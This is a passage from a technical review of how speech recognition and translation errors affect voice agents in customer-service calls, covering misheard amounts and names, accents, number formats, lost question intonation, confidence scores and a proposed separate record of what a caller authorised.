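AssemblyAI's system had the lowest word error rate of all 19 but came twelfth for values. A company that chose it for its word error rate would have had to correct values in nearly half of the recordings. The last column also agrees with the earlier multiplication for requests with several values. OpenAI's system got 91.8% of values right, and each recording has 4.94 values on average. Raising 0.918 to the power of 4.94 gives 0.66, close to the 0.687 of recordings in which the system got every value right.

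Across the 19 systems, the rank correlation between word error rate and recovered values was −0.28. (A correlation of −1 would mean that the system with fewer word errors always recovered more values.) An earlier version of the study, with 12 systems and a word error rate that penalised differences in number format, reported −0.73. With so few systems, the exact figure deserves little weight, but in either version a recogniser chosen by word error rate alone could recover far fewer values than expected.

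Number format can also inflate word error rate. If the correct transcript has "sesenta" and the recogniser writes "60", a scorer may wrongly count an error. *The Hidden Cost of Digits* (2026) points out that many researchers clean up transcripts with code released alongside Whisper, which does only basic clean-up for languages other than English. Differences in word error rate between languages may therefore partly reflect how each test handles numbers.

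Accuracy also varies widely between kinds of value. In the tests by Baumgartner and colleagues, the 19 systems recovered 93.7 per cent of numbers, dates, amounts and measurements, but only 75.3 per cent of contact details. The median system recovered 63 per cent of email addresses and 55 per cent of postal addresses. The speakers were carefully reading prepared text aloud, so accuracy may be lower on live calls, particularly for amounts. Callers often have to give a name or code to sign in, so errors like these can stop a call before it gets to the request. In tests by Bogavelli and colleagues, the share of simulated callers who managed to sign in ranged from 60 to 92 per cent, depending on the system.

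Another approach is to measure how transcription errors affect a language model's answers. Pulikodan, K and colleagues (2025) propose an answer error rate for this in *An approach to measuring the performance of Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) models*. One language model writes questions about the correct text. Another answers each question twice, once from the correct text and once from the transcript, and a stronger model judges whether the two answers mean the same thing. The answer error rate is the share of questions for which the answers differ in meaning.

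On English audiobook recordings, the recogniser with the fewest word errors (2.8 per cent) still changed 26.4 per cent of the language model's answers, while the one with the most (8.7 per cent) changed 30.1 per cent. Pulikodan and colleagues suggest that recognisers of all sizes fail on the same uncommon words and that a language model can't restore them. This may partly explain the small difference, but the study doesn't report how often the answers differ when the model reads the correct text both times, so some of the 26.4 per cent could be ordinary variation between two attempts. The score also depends on the questions used, so an error in an amount doesn't affect it unless a question is about that amount.

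The same study tested whether a language model could correct the transcripts when given only an instruction to do so. The model cut one recogniser's word error rate on poor transcripts from 20.5 to 11.6 per cent, but it raised the rate on the best audiobook transcripts from 2.8 to 4.3 per cent because it changed words that were already right. A company with a good recogniser could therefore make its transcripts worse by adding this step.

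### Accents and mixed languages

Zhou, Bartelds and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry, I Didn’t Catch That*, asked 78 people in the United States to record the phrase "I'm on" followed by each of 29 San Francisco street names. They gave the 2,262 recordings to 15 speech recognisers, including some tuned for telephone calls, and counted a name as right if the spelling matched how it sounds. On average, the recognisers got 44 per cent of the names wrong. Such a short phrase gives almost no context, and many of the names have Spanish or other foreign origins.

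Accuracy was 64 per cent for people who named English as a primary language and 46 per cent for those who didn't. The gap appeared in all four families of recognisers, but only 10 of the 78 people were in the second group. In a second set of recordings, 97 people with at least one primary language other than English read street names from 12 American cities. The Whisper models got about 24 per cent of the names right.

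Error rates can vary just as much by accent among people who use English every day. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025) found average word error rates as low as 12 to 18 per cent for Kenyan and Ugandan English, but two or three times as high for West and North African accents. Most of the recognisers had word error rates above 40 per cent on African names, numbers and spoken financial commands.

Callers who mix languages may say a number in one language in the middle of a sentence in another. A converter that handles only Spanish number words can't turn "sixty" into 60. The street names and workplace messages were all in English, so neither test gives an error rate for mixed speech. A company with many bilingual callers would have to measure that rate on its own calls.

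### What translation does to a correct transcript

The translator can change a value even when the recogniser gets every word right. The transcripts below are correct, but each could plausibly be misread.

| Transcript | What the caller meant | Possible misreading |
|---|---|---|
| soy núria vives | I'm Núria Vives | I'm Núria, you live |
| 1.250 euros (in Spain or Germany) | 1,250 euros | 1.25 euros |
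| 3/7/2026 (in Spain) | 3 July 2026 | 7 March 2026, in American order |
| 2.5 lakh rupees | 250,000 rupees | 25,000 or 2.5 million rupees |
| un billón de pesos | 1,000,000,000,000 pesos | one billion (1,000,000,000) pesos |

The surname *Vives* also means "you live", so a translator that doesn't recognise it as a name may translate it. Capital letters would help, but transcripts don't always include them, and they don't reliably indicate names. In the dictation scripts of *Beyond Word Error Rate*, only 156 of the 327 words capitalised mid-sentence were names.

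A name may have several spellings in another alphabet. A program can replace the letters one by one or follow the pronunciation, and the results often differ. *Linear Script Representations in Speech Foundation Models Enable Zero-Shot Transliteration* (2026) gives the example of a Korean phrase that becomes "gajcugo issda" by letters and "gachugo itda" by sound. The Greek first name Γιάννης appears in English as Giannis, Yiannis or Yannis. All three are reasonable, but a search for one may miss a customer whose record has another.

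Some number errors start when the recogniser writes spoken words as digits. A Spanish caller who says "tres de julio" (3 July) has named the month, so the date becomes ambiguous only if the software shortens it to 3/7, which can also mean 7 March. Swapping day and month gives another valid date for 132 days of the year, or 36 per cent. Similarly, "mil doscientos cincuenta" is clear in speech, but "1.250" can mean either 1,250 or 1.25.

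Kaye (2026), in *Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations*, measured how well five small language models convert times, dates and numbers between English and German. Each model translated 700 real sentences from parliamentary debates, medical documents and news commentary, and earned one point for the right value and another for the right format. The best model, Qwen3-4B, scored 92 per cent for numbers going into German and 88 per cent going into English, but only 81 and 64 per cent for dates. The average over all models and tasks was about 50 per cent. A correct value in the wrong format also lost a point, so this average is not the share of values that were correct. The scorer accepted both British and American date order, so the results don't show how often a model swapped day and month.

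Translating large units between English and Chinese requires moving the decimal point, because English groups digits in thousands, while Chinese has words for ten thousand (*wan*) and a hundred million (*yi*). *Investigating Numerical Translation with Large Language Models* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on sentences from business data. On average, the models translated about 99 per cent of ordinary decimals correctly, but only 82 per cent of large units into Chinese and 78 per cent into English. In one example, a small Llama model translated a company's assets of 350 billion dollars as 35 billion, and a much larger one translated them as 3.5 trillion.

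The nine models date from 2024 or earlier, and the best translated about 95 per cent of large units correctly into Chinese and 99 per cent into English, so current systems may well do better. Neither Tang's team nor Kaye tested lakh (100,000), crore (10 million) or the Spanish *billón* (a million million). Household customers rarely mention a *billón*, but lakh is an everyday unit in India, and it may be mistranslated because it needs the same kind of conversion as the Chinese units.

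The two studies reached different conclusions about the best remedy. Tang and colleagues had a language model find each number and its translation, then used an ordinary conversion program to check the pair and replace wrong values. This did better than giving the translating model the conversion rules or telling it to work step by step. In Kaye's tests, automatic correction did worst, with an average score of 27 per cent, while adding rules to the instructions raised the average from 50 to 53 per cent. That gain met the study's threshold for significance only when the instructions also named the British and German formats. The difference may come from the correction programs rather than the idea of automatic correction. Kaye's version searched for numbers with fixed text patterns and passed them to a program designed to read dates. A correction program can introduce errors if it misidentifies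 a number, so it needs testing on the language pair and formats it will handle.

### Word lists

A company usually knows many of the names its callers may say, so it can give the speech recogniser a list of customers, products or streets to weight more heavily, a technique called contextual biasing. Huber and Waibel (2026), in *How to Recognize New Words*, compared two such methods for Whisper with three language models that take in audio and accept a word list in their instructions. The Whisper methods cut the error rate on listed words by up to 88 per cent in relative terms, with little effect on other words. The audio language models did very well on read speech but less well on other recordings, and their results depended on the number of irrelevant words in the list and the order of the words in the instructions.

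Longer lists contain more names that sound alike. *BR-ASR* (Gong, Lv and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by first selecting the entries that best fit the audio, which cuts a list of 200,000 to about 20 for the recogniser to consider. Growing the list to 200,000 entries raised the error rate on listed words by 2.9 percentage points on the harder of two audiobook tests.

Giving a recogniser a list of possible names doesn't help if it can't tell them apart. For the models that accept instructions, Zhou and colleagues included all 29 street names in the instructions, and average accuracy was still only 76 per cent. Telling the models just to expect an address had almost no effect. Training worked better for people whose primary language wasn't English, the group the models had recognised least accurately. Training on fewer than 1,000 synthetic recordings of the street names in varied accents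 improved accuracy for this group by nearly 60 per cent relative to the original models.

A list can also make the recogniser write a listed name that the caller never said. *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026) traces this problem, called over-biasing, back to the early research on word lists and cites a warning about it in Google's documentation. Suppose that Núria Vives is a new customer and the list contains another customer named Vivas. From the sound alone, the recogniser gives Vives a probability of 0.6 and Vivas 0.4. If the list multiplies the weight of Vivas by five, the weights become 0.6 and 2.0, and Vivas becomes the more likely name, at 77 per cent. (These figures are invented.) The list helps existing customers but makes errors more likely for people who aren't on it, such as new customers, relatives who call on someone's behalf, and recipients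 of a first payment.

Some tests find little harm, but a small rise in word error rate can hide errors in names. *Lightweight Prompt Biasing for Contextualized End-to-End ASR Systems* (2025) reports that a list full of irrelevant entries raised the rate by only 0.06 percentage points. If names were as rare as in the dictation test above and all the extra errors fell on names, that rise could mean that about one name in 28 had gone wrong. To measure the harm, a company would have to test the list with callers whose names are not on it and count how often the recogniser writes a listed name instead.

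### Customer records and fixed formats

Software can also compare a finished transcript with a database. Zhou and colleagues in effect tested this when they looked up the output of a small Whisper model in Google Maps, which can correct some misspellings, such as "Alemony" for Alemany Boulevard. For 9 per cent of the recordings the search found no place, which at least shows that something is wrong. Other errors led to a real place, but not the one the speaker meant. Excluding failed searches and a few results more than 20 miles away, the places found were on average 1.26 miles from the right one for people whose primary language was English and 2.4 miles for the others.

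A match in a large database is therefore weak evidence that a name is right. In *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech* (2026), a language model identified speakers from transcripts of public meetings. It produced 92 full names that a human reader hadn't found and that the researchers flagged as possibly invented, and 22 of them matched a real person in a voter database. The researchers were reassured that most did not match, but a company that opens an account based on a name has more reason to worry about the 22 that did.

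The search is safer if the company first narrows the list of possible names. If the caller's telephone number leads to one account, the software only has to decide whether the transcript is compatible with "Vives", instead of picking the closest of 200,000 names. A relative may still be calling from the same number. Context can also help. In the classroom study, matching by sound alone turned Margaret Mead into "margaret mit", while a language model that also had the surrounding words chose the correct name. Context is less useful for customers' names, because a call about a bill contains few clues to them, unlike an anthropology lecture that mentions Mead.

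A company can check values it already has on file as the caller gives them. Ray and Barres (2026), in *τ-Elicitation*, tested this in simulated English calls in which voice agents had to collect several values. The share of calls with every value correct rose from 64 to 82 per cent when the system checked each value before moving on and allowed another try. The company can't check a new address or the amount of a new payment this way, because it has nothing to compare them with.

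Fixed formats limit the possible values even without a customer record. Ray and Barres tested agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI on collecting single values. A task counted as successful only if the agent got the value exactly right in each of three calls, one ordinary, one noisy and one with interruptions. The agents succeeded with 60 per cent of dates and 47 per cent of telephone numbers, compared with 30 per cent of personal names, 8 per cent of email addresses and 3 per cent of invented brand-like names. The researchers think the predictable formats of dates and telephone numbers explain part of the difference. The agents did worst with medicine names, at 2 per cent, because they didn't have the standard list those names come from.

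A recogniser that accepts only digits restricts the output even further. It can't write "fine" for "nine", because "fine" isn't in its vocabulary, but it can still confuse "sixteen" with "sixty". The small digit recognisers in *Digits micro-model for accurate and secure transactions* were nonetheless highly accurate on two-digit numbers, so training on this narrow task seems to help as well. Account numbers can also include check digits, which are calculated from the rest of the number, so that software can detect most mistakes. Amounts have no check digits, so unless a bill or spending limit rules out a misheard amount, the company has to check with the caller, for example by reading the amount back or asking them to key it in.

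## Tests of whether questions, permissions and refusals survive translation

Software can copy every name and amount correctly and still mishandle a call if it misclassifies what the caller is doing, such as asking a question, giving permission or refusing. Núria Vives asked about a charge, and the language model recorded that she agreed to it, which would have been just as wrong if the amount had been correct.

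Speakers signal a speech act in several ways, and languages rely on them to different degrees. English usually marks a question by word order, but people also say "You're charging me?" with a rising voice. Japanese speakers can end a question with the particle *ka*, and Mandarin speakers can use *ma*. Verb mood can distinguish an order from a question or statement. To order a charge, Núria would have said *cóbrenme* ("charge me") instead of *me cobran*. Sometimes only the context shows which speech act is meant. "Sixty euros" authorises a payment if it answers "How much would you like to pay now?", but not if it answers "How much was your last bill?"

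A plain transcript keeps word order, particles and verb endings if the recogniser got them right, but it loses the pitch of the voice and often the punctuation. The live French transcripts in Bertin-Lemée, Klein and colleagues' *Robust Translation of French Live Speech Transcripts* (2022) had no punctuation or sentence boundaries, although the recogniser logged pauses. Later stages have the earlier turns as context only if the system passes them on.

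Even a recording may not show which meaning the speaker intended. *Prosody* (2017), an overview of the rhythm and melody of speech, notes that speakers don't always use their voice to resolve an ambiguity, and that context can override these vocal cues when they do.

### How one speech act turns into another

The invented examples below show some common confusions. The transcripts have the right words but no punctuation.

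| Transcript | What the caller meant | Possible wrong translation |
|---|---|---|
| han cancelado mi reserva (Spanish) | Have you cancelled my booking? | They have cancelled my booking |
| puede cancelarlo (Spanish) | Is it possible to cancel it? | You may cancel it |
| cancélelo si no hay comisión (Spanish) | Cancel it if there is no fee | Cancel it, yes, there is no fee |
| no cancele la reserva (Spanish) | Don't cancel the booking | No, cancel the booking |
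| kyanseru dekimasu (Japanese) | Can I cancel? | You can cancel |
| hai, after "So you're not cancelling?" (Japanese) | That's right, I'm not | Yes, I am |
| hai, while the agent reads out the terms (Japanese) | I'm listening | Yes, I agree |

*Puede cancelarlo* is especially risky because it has three readings. As a question, it can be an enquiry or a polite request, like "Can you cancel it?" in English. As a statement, it gives permission. A question mark rules out the statement but doesn't show whether the caller wants the order cancelled or is only comparing options.

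In the conditional example, the caller's permission depends on one short word. *Si* ("if") and *sí* ("yes") differ only in stress, which writing shows with an accent. Transcribing *si* as *sí* turns the condition into a claim that there is no fee. In *no cancele la reserva* ("don't cancel the reservation"), a pause after *no* reverses the instruction to "no, cancel the reservation". A comma marks that pause in writing, but a transcript without punctuation omits it.

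The Japanese example *kyanseru dekimasu* has no subject, so an English translator has to supply "I" or "you". Translating *hai* in Japanese or *ne* in Korean as "yes" can reverse the answer to a negative question. An English "yes" to "Aren't you cancelling?" normally means that the caller is cancelling, whereas *hai* and *ne* usually mean that the caller is not. Both words can also just show that someone is listening, like "uh-huh" in English.

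Korean relies heavily on intonation at the end of a sentence. Depending on it, the polite form *chwisohaeyo* can mean "I'm cancelling", "Are you cancelling?" or "Cancel it". Cho, Lee and colleagues (2018) therefore designed a classifier, described in *Speech Intention Understanding in a Head-final Language*, that separates statements, questions, commands and several other types of utterance.

A written Korean question can be ambiguous even with a question mark. *Text Matters but Speech Influences* (2019) gives the example *myeot gae gajyeoga*, which can mean "How many are you taking?" or "Are you taking some?", depending on intonation. "Yes" is a sensible answer only to the second question.

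### Missing and restored punctuation

Mizumoto, Yamazaki and colleagues (2023), in *Dialogue Systems Can Generate Appropriate Responses without the Use of Question Marks?*, measured how much a missing question mark matters in Japanese. They gave four dialogue systems 100 questions from each of three conversation collections, along with the preceding turns. Each question had three versions, ending with a question mark, a full stop or no punctuation. Japanese speakers then judged whether each response answered the question.

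On transcripts of casual conversation, the systems answered 92 to 97 per cent of questions that had a question mark, but only 65 to 82 per cent of those without punctuation. An incorrect full stop did about as much harm as no punctuation. For 34 of the questions, the researchers also compared versions with and without the particle *ka*.

| System | With *ka*, no punctuation | Without *ka*, question mark | Without *ka*, no punctuation |
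|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on Twitter replies | 94% | 100% | 41% |
| In-house model, 40 billion parameters | 94% | 97% | 44% |
| In-house model, 80 billion parameters | 100% | 100% | 56% |
| GPT-3.5 | 97% | 94% | 76% |

The question mark made little difference to the systems when a question included *ka*. When both were missing, even GPT-3.5 failed on about a quarter of the questions. Newer models can probably infer more from context, but the preceding turns don't always help. One user asked whether a friend had cheered up, and two of the systems replied "That's good to hear", as if the user had said that the friend had.

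A company can use another program to restore the punctuation. *Efficient Punctuation Restoration via Weighted Lookahead Scoring Method for Streaming ASR Systems* (2026) describes one for live transcripts. After each word, a language model scores four options (a comma, a full stop, a question mark or nothing) using the words before and a few words after. The program can't change the caller's words because it only chooses among these options.

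A separate program that punctuates the transcript has no access to the audio, so it can only guess whether a caller said "me cobran sesenta euros hoy" as a question or as a complaint. Later stages cannot distinguish the question mark or full stop it adds from the recogniser's own output. A recogniser that writes punctuation itself, as Whisper does, can at least use the caller's pitch.

Repairing a transcript can still improve the translation in other ways. Bertin-Lemée and colleagues trained a program to restore punctuation and capital letters in French transcripts and correct some misheard words before translation into English. On speeches from the European Parliament, this raised the BLEU score from 28.6 to 32.7. Training the translator on artificially damaged transcripts raised the score to 35.2.

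The translator trained on damaged text did better on average than the two-step system, but not on every sentence. In one example, it joined a speaker's closing "thank you" to the previous sentence and produced "Thank you for all the other things", while the two-step system translated the passage correctly.

The repair program could also interfere with negation. In everyday French, speakers often drop *ne*, the first half of a negation, and *pas mal* (literally "not bad") often means "quite well". When one speaker said that some things "fonctionnent pas mal", the program inserted a *ne*, and the English translation became "did not work badly", which is weaker praise. A similar change could do more damage in a service call, where a negation often distinguishes a refusal from permission.

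Di Nuovo (2023), in *An experiment in error analysis of real-time speech machine translation*, studied a system that the European Parliament was developing to transcribe and translate its debates. Four reviewers marked errors in transcripts and translations in six languages. The biggest problem in the transcripts was misplaced sentence boundaries, which often affected the translations. The reviewers disagreed about which kind of segmentation error was more common, so the study doesn't give a reliable rate.

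In one French speech, the recogniser split a sentence about a good use of the most advanced technologies into "Here is a good use. The most advanced technologies." The Italian translation kept the break. The same kind of error could split "cancélelo si no hay comisión" ("cancel it if there is no fee") after the first word. A program that processes each sentence as it arrives would then receive "Cancel it" as a complete instruction and might act on it before receiving the condition.

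These errors don't show up in the word error rate, which was between 2.8 and 9.0 per cent for the speeches the reviewers examined. Neither BLEU nor the reviewers' set of error categories measures changes to negations, conditions or modal verbs such as "can" and "may" separately, so the French and European Parliament studies don't show how often translation changes them.

### Pairs of sentences that differ only in the voice

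Researchers can test whether a translation system uses the speaker's voice by giving it the same words spoken in two ways. *Speech is More Than Words* (Tsiamas, Sperber and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test of this kind called ContraProST. GPT-4 wrote English sentences whose meaning depends on how they are said, and translated each reading into German, Spanish and Japanese. A speech synthesiser then spoke each English sentence both ways. The test has about 1,300 to 1,400 pairs per language. In 173 of them, the readings differ only in whether the sentence is a statement or a question, as in "You cancelled the order" said with a falling or a rising voice. The rest cover stress, pauses, emotion and politeness.

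The system translates both recordings. On the strictest measure, it solves a pair only if each translation is closer to its own reference than to the other recording's. The table gives the average over the three languages and all kinds of pairs for five of the 31 model versions in the study.

| System | What the translating part receives | Pairs solved |
|---|---|---|
| SALMONN-13B | Audio | 14.8% |
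| Seamless, direct | Audio | 13.1% |
| Seamless, as a cascade | Transcript that can include punctuation | 8.9% |
| Whisper and the translator NLLB | Transcript that can include punctuation | 5.2% |
| HuBERT and NLLB | Transcript without punctuation | 2.5% |

The two Seamless rows are the fairest comparison because the cascade and the direct-audio system use the same model family. Direct access to the audio helped, but the model still failed on most pairs. Intonation was the only category that the systems solved consistently, and cascades could also solve it because the recogniser could write a question mark. A recogniser that punctuates well may therefore be nearly as useful as a direct-audio model for telling questions from statements.

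In an earlier test of Korean question words, Zhou and colleagues (a different Zhou from the one in the street-name study) also found that direct translation did better. Tsiamas and colleagues report that Whisper did better when it translated the sound directly than as part of a cascade.

Some newer systems write a transcript first but keep the audio available while they translate. In theory, this combines the advantages of both designs. Romero-Díaz, Gállego and colleagues (2025), in *Listening or Reading?*, tested this approach on the German and Spanish parts of ContraProST. Their model scored 16.62 with the audio available and 15.33 when it translated from the transcript alone. They gave half credit for tied comparisons, so these scores aren't comparable with those in the table above.

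The model hardly used the audio, which made up only about 2 per cent of the input's measured contribution to the translation. When the researchers replaced parts of the correct transcripts with fluent but false text, such as "the sun shines" for "the crust is", the translations got worse at almost the same rate with the audio as without it.

The researchers put false text into a quarter of the training examples to teach the model to check the transcript against the audio. The audio's share of the contribution rose to about 5 per cent, and the ContraProST score rose to 17.65. After this training, translation quality fell only slightly when up to 30 per cent of a transcript's words were false. This resistance to recognition errors may matter more in a service call than the small gain on ContraProST.

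ContraProST tests only translation from English speech into other languages, whereas a service agent that works through English has to translate callers like Núria into English. Spanish and Japanese callers rely less on word order to mark questions than English speakers do, so a system that does well on English questions could do worse on theirs.

### Translation scores that miss the difference

A company could use quality estimation programs, which score translations automatically, to look for these errors. Züfle, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation*, tested such programs on the ContraProST recordings, giving them a right and a wrong translation of each. Programs that read only the transcript were right exactly half the time. The two recordings in a pair have the same transcript, so these programs choose the same translation for both and are wrong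 for one.

Giving the scorers the audio made little difference. On the intonation pairs, BLASER chose correctly 56 per cent of the time, and no other scorer did significantly better than chance. Telling an audio language model to listen for questions, stress and emotion did not consistently improve its results either.

The same weakness affects the comparison of translation systems by Papi and colleagues, which relied on quality estimation. Its scores, including the cascades' good results on emotional speech, provide little evidence about whether questions remained questions after translation.

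### Whether direct-audio models use what they receive

A direct-audio model receives the rise in the caller's voice but may not use it. Peng and Nuchged (2026) tested whether models do in *Represented but Ignored*, using 430 English recordings of questions and statements with matched or nearly matched words. They asked four models whether each recording was a question or a statement. For comparison, they also gave the models the transcript alone, and the transcript with a written note about the speaker's intonation.

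They then calculated how much of the possible improvement the audio provided:

recovery = (score with audio − score with transcript) / (score with written note − score with transcript).

Suppose a hypothetical model recognises 10 per cent of the questions from the transcript, 90 per cent with the written note and 34 per cent from the audio. Its recovery is (34 − 10)/(90 − 10), or 30 per cent. The actual recovery was 36 per cent for Qwen2.5-Omni, 31 for Phi-4-multimodal, 30 for Audio Flamingo 3 and zero for DeSTA2.5-Audio, which answered "statement" for every recording unless the written note indicated otherwise.

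Peng and Nuchged could still tell questions from statements, at least partly, from the models' internal states, and in DeSTA's states the two were perfectly separable. By changing those states directly, they could make the models answer "question" much more often. A strong enough change also made the models label some statements as questions, so this isn't a ready-made repair. Züfle and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their scorers, some of which encoded intonation accurately but did not use it when rating a translation.

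The four models are fairly small and openly available. The test didn't include larger commercial ones such as GPT-Realtime-2, and it asked only for a label. *Hear2Act* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the voice changes what an assistant does. Its simulated customers ask for help with flights, housing, healthcare and other services, and each has three needs that the first request doesn't mention. The assistant has to find the best of 11 options by asking questions and making recommendations.

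In the most relevant version of the test, a customer who dislikes part of a recommendation shows it only through tone. The customer might say "That could work..." in a hesitant synthetic voice. A careful assistant would ask what is wrong, but one that reads only the transcript may take the words as acceptance.

The researchers tested two audio models, Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen2-Audio. On average, the models found the best option in 14.3 per cent of conversations with the transcript alone and 15.1 per cent with the audio added. The researchers then had each model first listen and write down whether the customer seemed satisfied, then use that note and the transcript to decide what to do. The success rate rose to 39.6 per cent, close to the 40.5 per cent the models reached with a note that was always correct.

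In both experiments, a written note helped the models far more than the sound did. A company that uses a direct-audio model may get better results by having it note in writing how the caller spoke before it chooses an action. Even with a written note, the models in *Hear2Act* failed in about 60 per cent of conversations.

### A separate record of what the caller authorised

During Núria's call, the language model has to write a summary or issue a tool call. "The customer asked about a 60-euro charge" and "The customer authorised a 60-euro charge" differ by only a few words, but the company may take her money only if she authorised the charge. The `charge_card` command has no field to record whether she asked about the charge or authorised it.

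A company could add a record that keeps these decisions apart, for example like this:

| Caller's words | Speech act | Action | Values | Condition | May the system act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¿Me cobran sesenta euros hoy? | Question | Charge card | 60 euros, today | None | No |
| Cancélelo si no hay comisión | Conditional authorisation | Cancel order | Order number | No fee | Only if there is no fee |
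| No cancele la reserva | Refusal | Cancel booking | Booking number | None | No |
| Hai, while the agent reads out the terms | Unclear | Accept terms | Version of the terms | None | No, ask again |

The payment system would reject a charge unless the record contained an authorisation for the same action and values, with every condition met. Ordinary software could check this without interpreting any language. For a cancellation that depends on there being no fee, the software would look up the fee instead of relying on the model's statement that there was none.

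*Machines Getting with the Program* (2019) applies parts of this idea to labelling data. It sets out rules for recording what Korean questions and commands are about. The rules vary by type of question, and a yes-or-no question becomes a clause that starts with "if". Núria's question would become "if the company is charging her sixty euros today", which is hard to mistake for an instruction to charge her.

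If the language model fills in the record from "They charge me seventy euros today", it can write "authorisation" in the speech-act field, just as it wrote "agrees" in the summary. One safeguard is to make the model copy, in the original language, the words the caller used to give permission. Núria never gave permission, and "me cobran setenta euros hoy" doesn't authorise a charge whether it is read as a question or a statement, so a Spanish-speaking reviewer could see the mistake. The amount would still be wrong, because the recogniser wrote *setenta* before the model filled in the record.

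Copying the words *puede cancelarlo* doesn't show whether the caller is giving permission, which the phrase can do, so the record needs an "unclear" option and the agent has to ask. An answer such as "yes" or *hai* also means little on its own, so the record should include the exact question the caller heard, in the caller's language. These steps take time, and callers will tire of being questioned about every ordinary request. It makes sense to require the steps for payments, cancellations and other actions that are hard to undo, and to skip them when the caller only wants information.

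Liu and colleagues tested a much simpler version of such a record. After each turn, they gave five text models, including Claude Opus 4.6, a correct note saying whether the customer was satisfied with the recommendation. When customers expressed dissatisfaction only through their voice, the note raised the success rate by 36.8 percentage points and cut the share of conversations that ended too early on a poor option from 69.7 to 26.7 per cent. When customers stated their needs in words, the success rate rose by only 6.3 points.

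That is good evidence for storing such information separately, but the note had one field instead of four, and the researchers supplied the right answer. The test involved no translation and didn't check whether a customer had authorised a payment. The translation experiments used synthetic English sentences and political speeches rather than service calls, so they don't show how often a translated question leads to a charge or cancellation that the caller never authorised.

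## Experiments on fluent text that hides uncertainty

In a cascade, the recogniser often doesn't pass on its uncertainty about a caller's words, so later programs can't mark those words as unclear. Suppose the recogniser gave *setenta* (seventy) a probability of 0.55 in Núria's question and *sesenta* (sixty) 0.45. It passes on only *setenta*, without either probability, so the translator and the language model produce the same fluent sentence and the same 70-euro charge as they would if the probability of *setenta* had been 0.99. If the probabilities are accurate, 45 out of every 100 callers in this position get the wrong amount, and nothing in the English text distinguishes them from the other 55.

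An N-best list would keep the second candidate. Suppose, using invented figures, that Núria's account shows an unpaid bill of 60 euros, and that callers are nine times as likely to mention the amount of their bill as any other particular amount. The weights are then 0.45 × 9 = 4.05 for sixty and 0.55 for seventy, which makes sixty the better reading, at 88 per cent. A language model that receives only *setenta* can detect that it doesn't match the bill, but it can't determine whether *sesenta* was a close second or never a candidate.

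### What a confidence score means

Recognisers can also attach a confidence score to each word. These scores are well calibrated if they match how often the recogniser is right, so that about 90 per cent of words scored 0.9 are correct.

In a hypothetical transcript of 1,000 words, the recogniser gives 950 words an average score of 0.99, which predicts 940.5 correct words, and 940 are right. It gives the other 50 an average of 0.80, which predicts 40 correct words, but only 25 are right. The expected calibration error averages these gaps over all the words, giving (0.5 + 15)/1,000, or about 1.6 per cent. The maximum calibration error is the gap in the worst group, 15/50, or 30 per cent. The average error is low because most of the words are easy, but unusual names may well be in the small group where the scores are too high.

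Real scores show a similar pattern. Jia and Van hamme (2026), in *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR*, measured a recogniser's raw scores on English audiobooks and found an expected error of 1.67 per cent and a maximum of 17.91 per cent. Raw scores are usually too high, but some are too low because a recogniser looks for the sentence with the best total score and so sometimes picks a word that ranked second at its own position. That word's probability can't exceed 0.5, even if the word is plainly right in context. Jia and Van hamme trained a very small extra program to estimate confidence from the words' scores and ranks, which cut the expected error to 0.35 per cent and the maximum to 8.17 per cent.

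A recogniser gives no confidence score to a word it misses. If it drops *no* from "no cancele la reserva" (don't cancel the booking), the remaining words may all have high scores. Scores also vary with the speaker's emotion, the length of the utterance and the choice of recogniser, according to *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026), so 0.9 on one system may not mean the same as 0.9 on another.

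Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, tested how well speech recognisers' confidence scores identify wrong words. They ran 90 three-minute English recordings through nine recognisers and flagged every word that scored below a threshold. Depending on the recogniser, 41 to 55 per cent of the flagged words were wrong, and the flags caught 36 to 64 per cent of the wrong words. For Whisper, these figures averaged 48 and 54 per cent respectively. At those rates, a transcript with 40 wrong words would have about 45 flags, roughly half of them false alarms, and 18 errors without a flag.

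A live service would probably do worse. The researchers picked the best threshold for each transcript afterwards, which nobody can do during a call, and they excluded missing words. The average best threshold ranged from 0.55 to 0.94 across recognisers, so a company that changes supplier would have to set its threshold again.

### Letting a language model correct the transcript

Another way to use the recogniser's uncertainty is to give the whole N-best list to a language model and prompt it for the correct sentence. The model can choose a candidate, combine parts of several, or write something that is in none of them.

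In *CoVoGER*, Yang, Wan and colleagues (2025) tested this in 15 languages, using short volunteer recordings and five candidates per recording. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small language model, on candidate lists paired with the correct sentences. The table shows the results with the largest Whisper model. The error rate resembles word error rate but also counts punctuation. The average covers 14 languages because the researchers dropped Tamil, which most of the open models handled extremely poorly.

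| Language | Error rate of Whisper's first candidate | Error rate after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 30.2% | 12.1% |
| Catalan | 19.4% | 12.4% |
| English | 15.7% | 12.5% |
| German | 9.5% | 7.7% |
| Arabic | 48.4% | 50.1% |
| Estonian | 41.4% | 44.6% |
| Japanese | 33.0% | 39.7% |
| Average of 14 languages | 28.7% | 26.8% |

The average improved by 1.9 points, but about two thirds of that came from Chinese, and six of the 14 languages got worse. Part of the Chinese gain may come from spelling, since the candidates in one of the paper's examples mix simplified and traditional characters. The best of the seven language models the team trained brought the average down to 26.3 per cent.

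For translation, the system Seamless turned the speech directly into five candidate translations, and Qwen wrote a final version. The average BLEU score rose from 33.5 to 34.1 in the best setting. Again, a few languages account for most of the gain. Scores rose from 35.8 to 47.0 for English into Chinese and from 25.6 to 32.6 for English into Japanese, but they fell in ten of the 13 directions out of English, some only slightly. The score for Welsh into English fell from 55.0 to 49.0, so a company that serves Welsh speakers would have got worse translations by adding this step.

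Training mattered a great deal for Qwen, the smaller model. Without it, Qwen raised the error rate from 26.8 to 34.6 per cent on a sample of 100 recordings per language, an increase the researchers attributed to over-correction. GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model, lowered the rate from 26.8 to 23.7 per cent without training. Newer models may do better still, but an average error rate over ordinary sentences doesn't show whether a model gets customers' names right.

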